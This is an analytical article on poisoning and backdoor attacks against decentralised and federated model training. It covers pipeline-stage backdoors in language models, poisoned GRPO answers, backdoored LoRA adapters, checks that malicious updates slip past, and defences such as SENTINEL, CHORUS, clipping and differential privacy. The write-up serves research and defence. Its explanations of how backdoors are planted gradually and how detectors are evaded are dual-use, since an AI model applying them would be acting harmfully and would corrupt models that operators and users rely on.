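|---|---|---|
| Each node holds a copy of the model | An update to all parameters | Its share of the average, as in federated learning |
| Each node holds one stage of the model | Intermediate results for each batch it handles | Every update to its stage, if no other node holds a copy |
| Each node trains a small adapter | The adapter | Its share of the average that each recipient computes |
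| Each node generates answers for reinforcement learning | Text | Its share of the answers on which the others train |

Many consumer machines cannot hold a large model, so some systems split its layers into consecutive stages, a method called pipeline parallelism. Each node runs its own layers and passes the results, called activations, to the next stage. Gradients then pass back through the stages in reverse.

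In a pipeline of four nodes, one malicious node makes all the updates to its quarter of the model. It also affects the other three quarters, because later stages compute their updates from its activations and earlier stages from the gradients it sends back. Robust aggregation doesn't help here, because no other node computes updates for the same stage, so the server has nothing to compare the malicious updates with.

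Larger systems give each stage to several nodes. With 16 stages and eight nodes per stage, one malicious node is 0.8% of the 128 nodes but handles an eighth of the batches. If the system picks a node at random for each of the 16 stages, about 15% of batches pass through at least one malicious node when 1% of nodes are malicious, and about 99% do when 25% are.

### A backdoor in one stage

*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) tested what an attacker can achieve by controlling a single pipeline stage. Four nodes fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on conversations about finance, and the attacker controlled the second stage. A node in the middle of a pipeline has access to neither the prompts nor the model's answers, so it cannot poison the data.

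Before the real training, the attacker took the same starting model and trained it to comply with unsafe requests containing a trigger word, changing only the layers it would later hold. During the real training, it added the resulting changes to those layers in ten small portions.

With the trigger, the model handled only 6% of unsafe requests safely, down from 80%. It still learned the finance task about as well as without an attack, so monitoring the validation loss would have shown little. Ersoy and colleagues then trained the finished model to refuse unsafe requests, and the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of them.

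The same safety training erased the backdoor when the attacker added the whole change at the start. This is consistent with Kaur and colleagues' suggestion that gradual poisoning is harder to dilute.

The attacker needed to know which layers it would hold and the starting model, which is hard to keep secret from the people training it. The experiment tested one small model with no defence, and no other node held a copy of the attacked stage. If eight nodes held copies and averaged their parameters, each portion the attacker added would count for an eighth as much unless the attacker enlarged it.

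### Checking what passes between stages

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted verifier nodes between the stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of the activations and gradients it receives, and compares every new message with that average in four ways. The system bans a node immediately for an extreme deviation. Smaller deviations count as violations, and five violations also lead to a ban, although a long run of normal messages reduces the count.

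The main experiments trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 nodes. A quarter of the nodes at each stage were malicious, and a quarter of the malicious nodes were attacking at any one time. The table gives the loss at the end of training and the share of malicious nodes that the verifiers caught.

| What malicious nodes sent | Loss without checks | Loss with SENTINEL | Malicious nodes caught |
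|---|---|---|---|
| Honest results only | 3.82 | 3.82 | – |
| Activations of zero | 11.76 | 3.81 | 100% |
| Outdated activations | 7.68 | 3.84 | 100% |
| Random gradients | 9.60 | 3.82 | 100% |
| Gradients with noise modelled on "A Little Is Enough" | 4.17 to 4.22 | 3.94 to 3.97 | 75% to 79% |
| Gradients with some signs flipped | 3.93 to 3.99 | 3.94 to 3.99 | 0% |

A loss of 3.82 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 46 equally likely tokens. A loss of 11.76 corresponds to about 128,000 tokens, roughly the size of a Llama 3 model's vocabulary, so the model had learned nothing useful. The attacks that completely escaped the verifiers raised the number of tokens only to between 51 and 54.

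Dolatabadi and colleagues also prove that attackers who stay below the detection threshold can change the final model only by an amount proportional to that threshold. This result concerns general damage, and the experiments tested only attacks meant to disrupt training. A backdoored stage behaves almost normally until the trigger appears, so its activations might never cross the threshold.

In a harder test, three of the eight nodes at each stage were malicious and used a mixture of attacks. The verifiers caught 87% to 92% of them, and the final loss stayed within about 0.01 of the loss in a run without an attack. With a 4-billion-parameter model on 176 nodes, they caught 69%, and the loss was 0.05 higher than without an attack.

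These results require honest verifiers and honest nodes for the first and last layers. The running averages also need a warm-up period with only honest nodes, which took 1,000 of the 5,000 training steps.

The method also assumes that fewer than half the nodes at each stage are malicious, and the experiments ensured this by placing exactly two or three malicious nodes in each stage of eight. Random placement would often violate this assumption. If 32 of 128 nodes are malicious and the system randomly assigns all 128 to 16 stages of eight, at least one stage will have four or more malicious nodes over 80% of the time. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a formula for how many malicious nodes random assignment can tolerate, but for a system of this size and 99% confidence it gives no guarantee. With 100 nodes per stage, it would allow about 31% of all nodes to be malicious.

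### Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers takes much of the computing time, and text is small enough to send over a slow connection, so many nodes can share this work. Templar's *Checkpoint-One* describes plans for such a system, called Grail, alongside the platform that trained Covenant-72B.

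Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, attacked this arrangement with one malicious node out of four. The nodes exchanged answers, and each trained its own model on all of them. The malicious node sent correct answers with extra content, such as an irrelevant phrase. These answers received full marks because the scoring program checked only the format and the final result.

The nodes trained with a popular method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others to the same question. An answer with score r gets the weight

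(r − μ)/σ

where μ is the mean score in the group and σ the standard deviation. The method applies this one number to every token in the answer. It therefore reinforces the extra phrase as strongly as the reasoning that led to the correct result.

The formula gives rare successes a large weight. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and a share p of the group is correct. The mean is then p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so each correct answer has a weight of √((1 − p)/p). The next table applies this to a group of 12 in which only the poisoned answers are correct. The last column multiplies the weight by the poisoned share to measure the combined effect of the poisoned answers.

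| Poisoned answers out of 12 | Weight of each | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

A single poisoned answer out of 12 therefore has more than half the greatest possible effect. The advantage shrinks when honest nodes also answer correctly. With three poisoned answers, the combined effect falls from 0.43 to 0.25 if three of the nine honest answers are correct, and to 0.14 if six are. If all 12 answers are correct, none has an advantage over the others and the model learns nothing from the group.

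The attack's success also depends on how the nodes share the questions. If all of them answer the same questions, each group mixes honest and poisoned answers, and Blagoev and colleagues found that the attack failed when the malicious share was very low. If each node answers its own questions, the attacker supplies whole groups, including poor answers that make its poisoned ones look good by comparison. In that setup, the success rate hardly fell as the malicious share shrank.

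The experiments used models with 1.5 billion parameters, and the results are averages of five runs. Within about 40 training steps, nearly all the honest models' answers contained the attacker's phrase. An attack that inserted a false sum, 2 + 2 = 5, reached a success rate of about 90%. An unwanted software library appeared in just over half of the programs the honest models wrote. An attack meant to waste computing power more than doubled the length of their answers. Most of the attacks took longer to work on models with 3 billion parameters, which answered more questions correctly from the start.

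Rejecting answers with unusual scores would be a poor defence, because early in training the model learns mainly from its rare successes. Blagoev and colleagues tested two other defences. One checks whether each token is among the 50 to which the shared model assigns the highest probability at that point. This check stopped the phrase and the software library, but not the false sum, since "5" is a plausible token after "2 + 2 =". The check also requires all nodes to hold the same model.

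In the other defence, a separate language model with 14 billion parameters judges every answer. It blocked the phrase and the library completely. The false sum spread for about 50 steps before the honest models unlearned it. The judge also rejected about a quarter of the good answers in a separate test. Neither defence stopped the overlong answers, which were correct and came from the model itself, so stopping them would require a limit on length.

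None of the attackers tried to deceive the judge. A stronger check is possible when all nodes hold the same model and their software gives identical results on every machine. Each node can then publish its random seed, so that any other node can regenerate the answer and compare the two.

### One backdoored adapter among 16 nodes

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) greatly reduces the computing resources needed to fine-tune a large model. It keeps a large parameter matrix W fixed and trains two narrow matrices, A and B, so that the model uses W + AB. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the rank is 8, A and B together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. Organisations that cannot pool their data can each train their own A and B, called an adapter, and exchange adapters.

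*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studied 16 nodes fine-tuning a language model without a central server. In each of 24 rounds, every honest node trained its adapter and averaged it with those of its three neighbours. One malicious node poisoned 600 of its training examples so that its model refused any request containing a trigger word.

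The attacker was 6% of the network, but its adapter had a weight of a quarter in each neighbour's average. The attacker also ignored the adapters it received, so averaging never weakened its own copy of the backdoor. Repeated averaging with one node that never moves eventually brings all the others to that node's position in any direction that honest training does not affect.

By the last rounds, the backdoor worked on 48% to 63% of triggered requests at the attacker's neighbours, although they had never trained on a poisoned example. In one setting, the backdoor's success rate at the worst-affected honest node stayed near normal for 12 rounds and then rose to 78%. A shorter attack might therefore have achieved much less.

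Their defence, CHORUS, judges an adapter by its behaviour. The node that receives it runs two tests:

- It shows the adapter an example of a refusal next to a word of the node's own choosing, then sends a new request with that word. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal more readily than a clean one. All the nodes that received the adapter compare results and vote.
- It collects refusal phrases that the adapter tends to produce, then measures how much showing it each phrase raises the phrase's probability. An adapter that has memorised a phrase already gives it a high probability, so the example changes little.

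A node rejects the adapter if it fails either test. In the main setting, each test alone missed 8% to 10% of the malicious adapters, but together they missed none. The next table compares CHORUS with AlignIns, an earlier defence that rejects updates whose direction or signs differ from the rest.

| Model and data | Success rate, no defence | AlignIns | CHORUS | Honest adapters rejected, AlignIns | Honest adapters rejected, CHORUS |
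|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 48.2% | 23.0% | 1.9% | 37.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 53.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, Alpaca | 62.6% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 35.0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, Dolly | 60.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 35.7% | 4.7% |

The remaining 2.2% or less is about the rate at which clean models refuse such requests. AlignIns also stopped the backdoor in three of the four settings, and rejecting so many honest adapters raised the loss on ordinary data only slightly. Its average in the first row includes one run of three in which an honest node ended up fully backdoored. CHORUS was more reliable, but training took three to four times as long.

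Biswas and colleagues also ran CHORUS once with two attackers and once with three, and the attack success rate stayed below 3%. However, they had placed the attackers so that no honest node had more than one malicious neighbour. The vote works only if most of each node's neighbours are honest, so a node with three neighbours can tolerate only one attacker among them. Two attackers placed at random in this network would have about a 27% chance of sharing a neighbour. Both tests are also designed specifically to detect refusals, whereas a backdoor like the one in Ersoy and colleagues' experiment makes the model comply.

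### Adapters checked in two halves

When a central server combines LoRA adapters, it may average the A matrices and the B matrices separately, then multiply the two averages. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* that if the server also checks A and B separately, it never examines their product, even though only the product changes the model.

For example, suppose A and B are single numbers. Half the honest clients send A = 2 and B = 0.5, and the other half send A = 0.5 and B = 2, so every honest product is 1. A malicious client that sends A = 2 and B = 2 has a product of 4, even though honest clients also send each of those values. If two of ten clients do this, the averages of A and B each rise from 1.25 to 1.4, and the product that the server applies rises from 1.56 to 1.96.

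Dong and colleagues tested an attack on this weakness with ten clients, two of them malicious. All ten took part in every round. The malicious clients steered the shared adapter step by step toward one they had prepared, while keeping each matrix within the normal range. Three detection methods missed them almost entirely.

The damage varied a lot between models. ChatGLM, with 6 billion parameters, made more than three times as many grammatical errors, and its similarity to the reference answers fell from 0.76 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity score of a Llama model with 33 billion parameters did not change. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the paper's text reports a fall from 0.83 to 0.71, but its results table shows a rise from 0.77 to 0.83.

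The increase of "over 800%" in errors reported in the abstract starts from a low rate. In the Llama model with 7 billion parameters, the share of corrupted answers about geography and engineering rose from 0.81% to 7.56%. Across all topics, openly malicious answers rose from 1.4% to 6.6%. A fifth of the clients attacked in every round, yet the effect was modest compared with the backdoors that single nodes planted in the other experiments.

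The obvious remedy is to check the product AB as well. Dong and colleagues warn that computing it would sacrifice some of the efficiency that makes LoRA attractive. But checking only its length takes little computation, because the squared length of AB equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of (AᵀA)(BBᵀ), and at rank 16 both factors are only 16 by 16. A server could therefore clip the product's length, though an attacker could still choose its direction.

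## Studies at the scale of deployed federated systems

In simulations, most of the attacks that badly damaged a model's general accuracy needed control of at least 5% of clients. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, that would be 50 million phones, and the 25% that some studies assume would be 250 million. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar and colleagues, who include researchers at Google, tested poisoning with the share of clients an attacker might realistically control. They concluded that deployed systems are highly robust to attacks on general accuracy, even with simple defences.

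### What an attacker could realistically control

Their limits of 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning come from surveys and discussions with practitioners. Nobody has measured how many phones an attacker could take over for this purpose, so the limits are expert judgement, based mainly on cost.

An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and override their security, rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or compromise a popular app and use it to break into phones. At that price, buying 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, and buying 25% would cost $6.25 billion. The attacker would also have to evade anti-malware software and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the training software changes. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that the same engineers could use their access to steal passwords or commit advertising fraud.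 They add that someone able to compromise 10% or more of the phones, such as an insider at the app's developer, could probably control the server as well.

Data poisoners don't break into phones, so they can't see the model in training. They also can't learn anything useful by querying the model behind the phone's keyboard suggestions, because it is a different model. The study therefore considers only data poisoners who prepare their data in advance, and model poisoners who forge a new update each time the server selects them. *BadSampler* (2024), a later data-poisoning attack, uses the same practical limits in its experiments.

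Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical when the clients are organisations. An outsider would have to break into a bank or hospital with professional security and stay there throughout training, and a member that attacked the others would risk legal action. Their argument is less reassuring for a small federation, where a single dishonest member is a large share of the clients and doesn't need to hack anybody.

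### How much accuracy the attacks cost

The simulations covered three tasks. The last two columns show how many malicious clients each limit implies.

| Task | Clients | Sampled per round | Rounds | Malicious at 0.1% | Malicious at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | 34 | 3.4 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Shoppers' purchases | 5,000 | 25 | 500 | 5 | 0.5 |

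Data poisoners trained on wrong labels. Model poisoners computed an update that increased the loss, then scaled it to do as much damage as the server's aggregation rule allowed. Plain averaging doesn't limit the size of an update, so against it they multiplied the update by factors such as 10²⁰.

Without an attack, the model reached 82.3% accuracy on FEMNIST under plain averaging. Model poisoning at 0.01% reduced this by about 2 percentage points, and data poisoning at 0.1% reduced it by about 5. The drops in accuracy on the other two tasks were also small.

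The data poisoners in this test had far more data than Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. Each held 20,000 mislabelled characters, while an average honest client held about 20. Under the study's training settings, a malicious client would take about 10,000 local gradient steps per round and an average honest client about ten, so the malicious update could become much larger. When malicious clients held at most 100 times the average amount of data, the damage was negligible even with 10% of clients malicious. This is not entirely consistent with the researchers' description elsewhere in the paper of the losses under averaging as "non-trivial" and dependent on the dataset. They recommend limiting how much data each client can use.

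Robust aggregation and norm clipping reduced the damage further. Even when 1% of clients were malicious, the loss stayed below one point on all three tasks. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% model poisoners, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm clipping lost less than 5 points.

The study favours clipping because it takes little computation and requires only the length of each update. Multi-Krum compares every update with every other, which would mean about 21 million comparisons for the 6,500 phones in a recent Gboard round.

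### Why one client did not ruin the average

These results are consistent with the proof that a single client can control an average. Under plain averaging, selecting one model poisoner was enough to stop the model from learning, and rounds with only honest clients could hardly undo an update multiplied by 10²⁰.

The measured loss was small partly because the study scored each run by the model's highest accuracy in any round. A model that reaches 80% by round 150 and then collapses still scores 80%. The result therefore depends on how long the model trains before the first malicious client takes part.

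Suppose three of the 34,000 FEMNIST clients are malicious, or about 0.01%. If the server samples 50 clients per round, it has an 11% chance of never selecting a malicious one in 500 rounds. In half of all runs, the first malicious update arrives after about round 157, when the model has had time to learn a lot. Only about one run in 12 receives one in the first 20 rounds. The highest accuracy reached during a run can therefore be close to normal, although the model would be useless at the end of about 89% of runs.

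A real server could get a similar result by regularly testing and saving the model, but plain averaging alone would not protect the final version.

The two smaller simulations are harder to interpret. In a population of 1,000, a 0.01% share of malicious clients is a tenth of a client, and the description of the experiments leaves out how the researchers handled this. If they rounded up to one client, the real share was 0.1%. If they instead made each selected client malicious with a probability of 0.01%, one round in 400 would contain an attack. Only the FEMNIST simulation had enough clients for 0.01% of them to be at least one client.

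The protection that small samples provide also disappears in larger rounds. If 0.01% of phones are malicious and the server samples 6,500 per round, about 48% of rounds contain at least one malicious phone, and the chance that one appears in the first five rounds is 96%. Under plain averaging, a model poisoner could stop training before the model had learned much. A system of this size needs an enforced limit on the length of updates, even at the shares of malicious phones that the study considers realistic.

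### What the conclusion does not cover

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only availability attacks. They argue that these affect every user, are harder to carry out than backdoors, and can go unnoticed if the loss of accuracy is small. Houmansadr, a co-author, adds in his slides *On the True Risks of Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* that a backdoor affects only a tiny fraction of inputs and so doesn't hurt most clients. The slides also report that earlier work achieved one successful backdoor for every 50 to 500 data points the attacker supplied, a ratio of 0.002 to 0.02.

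These are reasons to study availability attacks, but they don't show that backdoors need more clients. Such a ratio is also of little use for judging a trigger phrase, because an attacker can use the phrase in any number of inputs once the model has learned it. In the next-word experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, which didn't limit the length of updates, a backdoor worked half the time when the attacker controlled 0.01% of clients, the study's limit for model poisoning.

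Clipping would make such an attack much harder, but data poisoners could still send many updates. At a share of 0.1%, they would contribute about 32,500 updates to a run as large as the recent Gboard one. That is 130 times the 250 documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, though each update would probably have less effect than a document did.

The accuracy losses under plain averaging are also larger than the word "robust" suggests. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that availability attacks matter because a fall in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% is significant for a deployed system, as it could help a competitor. By that standard, the 5-point loss on FEMNIST is significant too.

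### The price of fake and hijacked clients

The study assumes that operators keep out fake clients, on the grounds that a company whose system admits millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before it deploys federated learning. Large companies can check whether a phone and its software are genuine, but smaller services may have weaker checks.

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, compare the cost of different kinds of malicious client. They assume that an attacker can buy control of a hijacked device, such as a camera or router, for $1. Any such device can run a fake client, which has no real data. But they assume that only 1% of devices have the target application and its data, so the attacker has to buy 100 devices, for $100, to get one genuine client.

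A mixed attack uses a few genuine clients and many fake ones. The attacker trains an image generator on the genuine clients' data and gives the generated images to the fake clients. This helps the attacker estimate what honest updates look like and choose malicious ones that the aggregation rule will accept.

The next table shows the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, when 10% of clients were malicious. The simulation started with 1,000 clients and sampled 25 per round. The mixed attack used one genuine client and 110 fake ones.

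| Aggregation | Fake clients only ($112) | Mixed attack ($111) | Genuine clients only ($10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 27.0 | 42.5 | 43.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 39.8 | 54.2 | 55.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.3 | 35.2 | 49.3 |
| Norm clipping, limit 0.5 | 26.3 | 29.4 | 37.1 |
| Norm clipping, limit 2 | 58.0 | 73.7 | 73.7 |

The mixed attack caused most of the damage that the expensive attack did, at about a ninetieth of the cost. It is $1 cheaper than the fake-client attack because the hijacked client replaces an honest one, so the attacker needs one fewer device to reach 10%. Multi-Krum almost completely stopped fake clients without data, but giving them a single genuine client's images raised the loss from 1.3 to 35.2 points.

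With five genuine clients, Multi-Krum lost 47.8 points under the mixed attack when the fake clients used generated images, but only 6.5 points when they used copies of the originals. Mozaffari and colleagues explain that copied images produce overly similar updates, which give the attacker less information about how honest updates vary.

Clipping updates to a maximum length of 0.5 reduced accuracy without an attack from 83.7% to 78.9%, but a limit of 2 let the attackers do far more damage. A fixed limit also protects less as training converges. Honest updates shrink below the limit, but malicious clients can keep sending updates of the maximum length, so their relative influence grows. In one test with fake clients, this happened after about round 1,500 of 2,000.

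The damage also depended heavily on the task. The next table gives the loss in percentage points when all the malicious clients were genuine clients that the attacker controlled.

| Malicious share | CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum | CIFAR-10, clipping at 0.5 | FEMNIST, Multi-Krum | FEMNIST, clipping at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21.4 | 14.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 49.3 | 37.1 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 60.4 | 68.9 | 18.1 | 11.9 |
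| 30% | 64.1 | 68.9 | 39.6 | 29.9 |

Mozaffari and colleagues did not test shares of malicious clients below 5%. They also left out plain averaging because, they argued, a single malicious client can destroy the model. The earlier study, which Houmansadr also co-wrote, calls this belief incorrect for deployed systems. Both claims can be true if the earlier result means that the model can reach high accuracy before the first malicious client arrives.

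The prices are low because the simulated populations are small. If an app has a billion honest clients, an attacker would need about 111 million fake ones to make up 10% of all clients, which would cost $111 million. Taking over 10% of a billion genuine clients would cost $10 billion, and taking over 0.01% would cost $10 million. These estimates assume that the price per device stays the same at any quantity, which is unlikely for such large purchases. But a few hundred dollars might be enough for a small service with weak checks on who can join.

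### When the server cannot see individual updates

Robust aggregation requires the server to compare updates, but individual updates can reveal private data. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) warns that a dishonest operator could learn a lot about a person by inspecting their update before it is combined with others. Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the sum of the updates to the server.

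One method adds random numbers, called masks, that cancel in the sum. Suppose three clients have updates of 2, 3 and 7. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. The secret numbers are 50 for the first and second clients, 20 for the first and third, and 8 for the second and third:

- The first client sends 2 + 50 + 20 = 72.
- The second sends 3 − 50 + 8 = −39.
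- The third sends 7 − 20 − 8 = −21.

The server adds these up and gets 12, the sum of the real updates. If the masks are drawn at random from a large enough range, each message on its own reveals nothing about the update it masks.

The same masks can hide an attack. If the third client replaces its update of 7 with 700, it sends 672, and the sum becomes 705. The server may notice that the total is unusually large, but it can't tell which client caused this or remove that client's update. It also can't clip individual updates, calculate their median or trimmed mean, or measure the distances between them that Krum needs.

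One way around this is to judge the combined model instead. In *Fast, Private, and Protected*, Assumpcao and Villas (2025) have clients test each new model on their own data and report the loss. If the average loss is more than 25% higher than the last accepted model's, the server goes back to that model. It also lowers the reputation of every client that took part in the bad round, so it is less likely to select them again. Honest clients regain their reputation in later rounds, while persistent attackers keep losing theirs.

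One experiment tested a new method on an artificial dataset with 12 clients, one of them malicious. When the attacker sent random noise, plain averaging failed completely, while the new method reached about 80% accuracy, roughly the same as without an attack. The trimmed mean did about as well, but it is incompatible with secure aggregation.

The method is much less suited to phones. If one malicious update is enough to spoil a round, a server that samples 6,500 phones per round would have to discard about 48% of rounds when 0.01% of phones are malicious, and nearly all rounds when 0.1% are. Reputation would help little when most phones take part only once or rarely.

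A patient attacker might also stay below the 25% threshold by raising the loss gradually. The server compares each model with the last one it accepted, so an attacker who increased the loss by 20% in each of ten consecutive rounds would pass every check while raising the loss to about six times its original value. A backdoor that leaves the loss on ordinary data unchanged would also pass. The method is more likely to select clients that report high losses, so a malicious client could improve its chances of selection by reporting a falsely high loss.

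Another option is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that runs a specified program while hiding its data from the computer's operator. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* notes that Meta's Papaya system combines phones' updates in such an environment. In principle, a program there could clip each update or calculate a median without revealing any update to Meta. The paper also describes Intel's OpenFL, which uses protected environments on the clients' own machines to check that they ran the right training code. This makes it harder to forge an update, but a client can still train on bad data.

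### Clipping and privacy noise on phones

*Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes how Google has combined federated learning with secure aggregation and differential privacy. Differential privacy limits how much one phone's data can affect the trained model by capping the length of each update and adding enough random noise to hide any single phone's contribution.

Clipping updates on users' phones doesn't necessarily stop a model poisoner. In the training algorithm in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024), each phone clips its own update before sending it, and the server adds noise to the sum. This protects the privacy of users whose phones follow the procedure. But a hijacked phone could skip the clipping, and under secure aggregation the server would not see the length of its update. To prevent this, the system would need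 a further check, such as a cryptographic proof that the hidden update is within the limit.

Gboard phones use a timer that makes them wait, for example, three days before they can take part in training again. This restricts an attacker who poisons data without changing the software, but one who controls the software might be able to bypass the timer.

Against data poisoners, differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee. Choose any bad outcome, such as a finished model with a particular backdoor. If its probability is P without one phone's data, then with that data it is at most

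e^ε × P + δ

where smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. According to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024), more than 30 Gboard language models had ε between 0.994 and 13.69, with δ at 10⁻¹⁰. At the lowest ε, one phone can make the bad outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. At the highest, the factor is about 880,000, so the guarantee offers little protection.

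The guarantee also weakens quickly as the attacker adds phones, because ε is multiplied by k when the attacker controls k phones. Even at the lowest ε, ten phones raise the factor to about 21,000, and for 100,000 phones the bound is meaningless. The actual influence of these phones may be far smaller, since the formula covers the worst case. But differential privacy alone is not enough to prove that a model is safe from an attacker who controls 100,000 phones out of a billion, or 0.01%.

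*Toward provably private learning from federated data* describes Google's newer system for Gboard, in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates, and a program in protected environments on Google's servers does the training. Because phones no longer compute updates, an attacker who controls one can't forge an update or skip the clipping. The attacker can still upload false data, so the remaining threat is data poisoning.

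The new system's server collects the data before training starts, so it can also use every phone's data equally often and space these uses as far apart as possible. A phone that is available all day therefore can't gain extra turns in training, though it could still be more likely to contribute data. An attacker with many phones could also submit data from all of them.

Google's engineers can't check the uploaded data for poison because they can't read it. The program could include automatic checks, but an attacker could study them because the code is public. The protection also depends on the hardware, and current trusted execution environments have known security weaknesses.

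### No documented attack on a deployed system

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an attacker poisoning a deployed federated learning system. This is some evidence that attackers are not frequently making models useless, because operators would probably notice such attacks, even if they didn't always disclose them.

The lack of known cases is much weaker evidence against subtle attacks than against obvious ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85%. A backdoor may not affect ordinary accuracy at all, and secure aggregation makes it difficult to trace a suspicious change to a particular phone. The lack of known cases could also mean that attackers have easier ways to make money from hijacked phones, in which case we could infer little from it about how many phones a successful attack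 would need.
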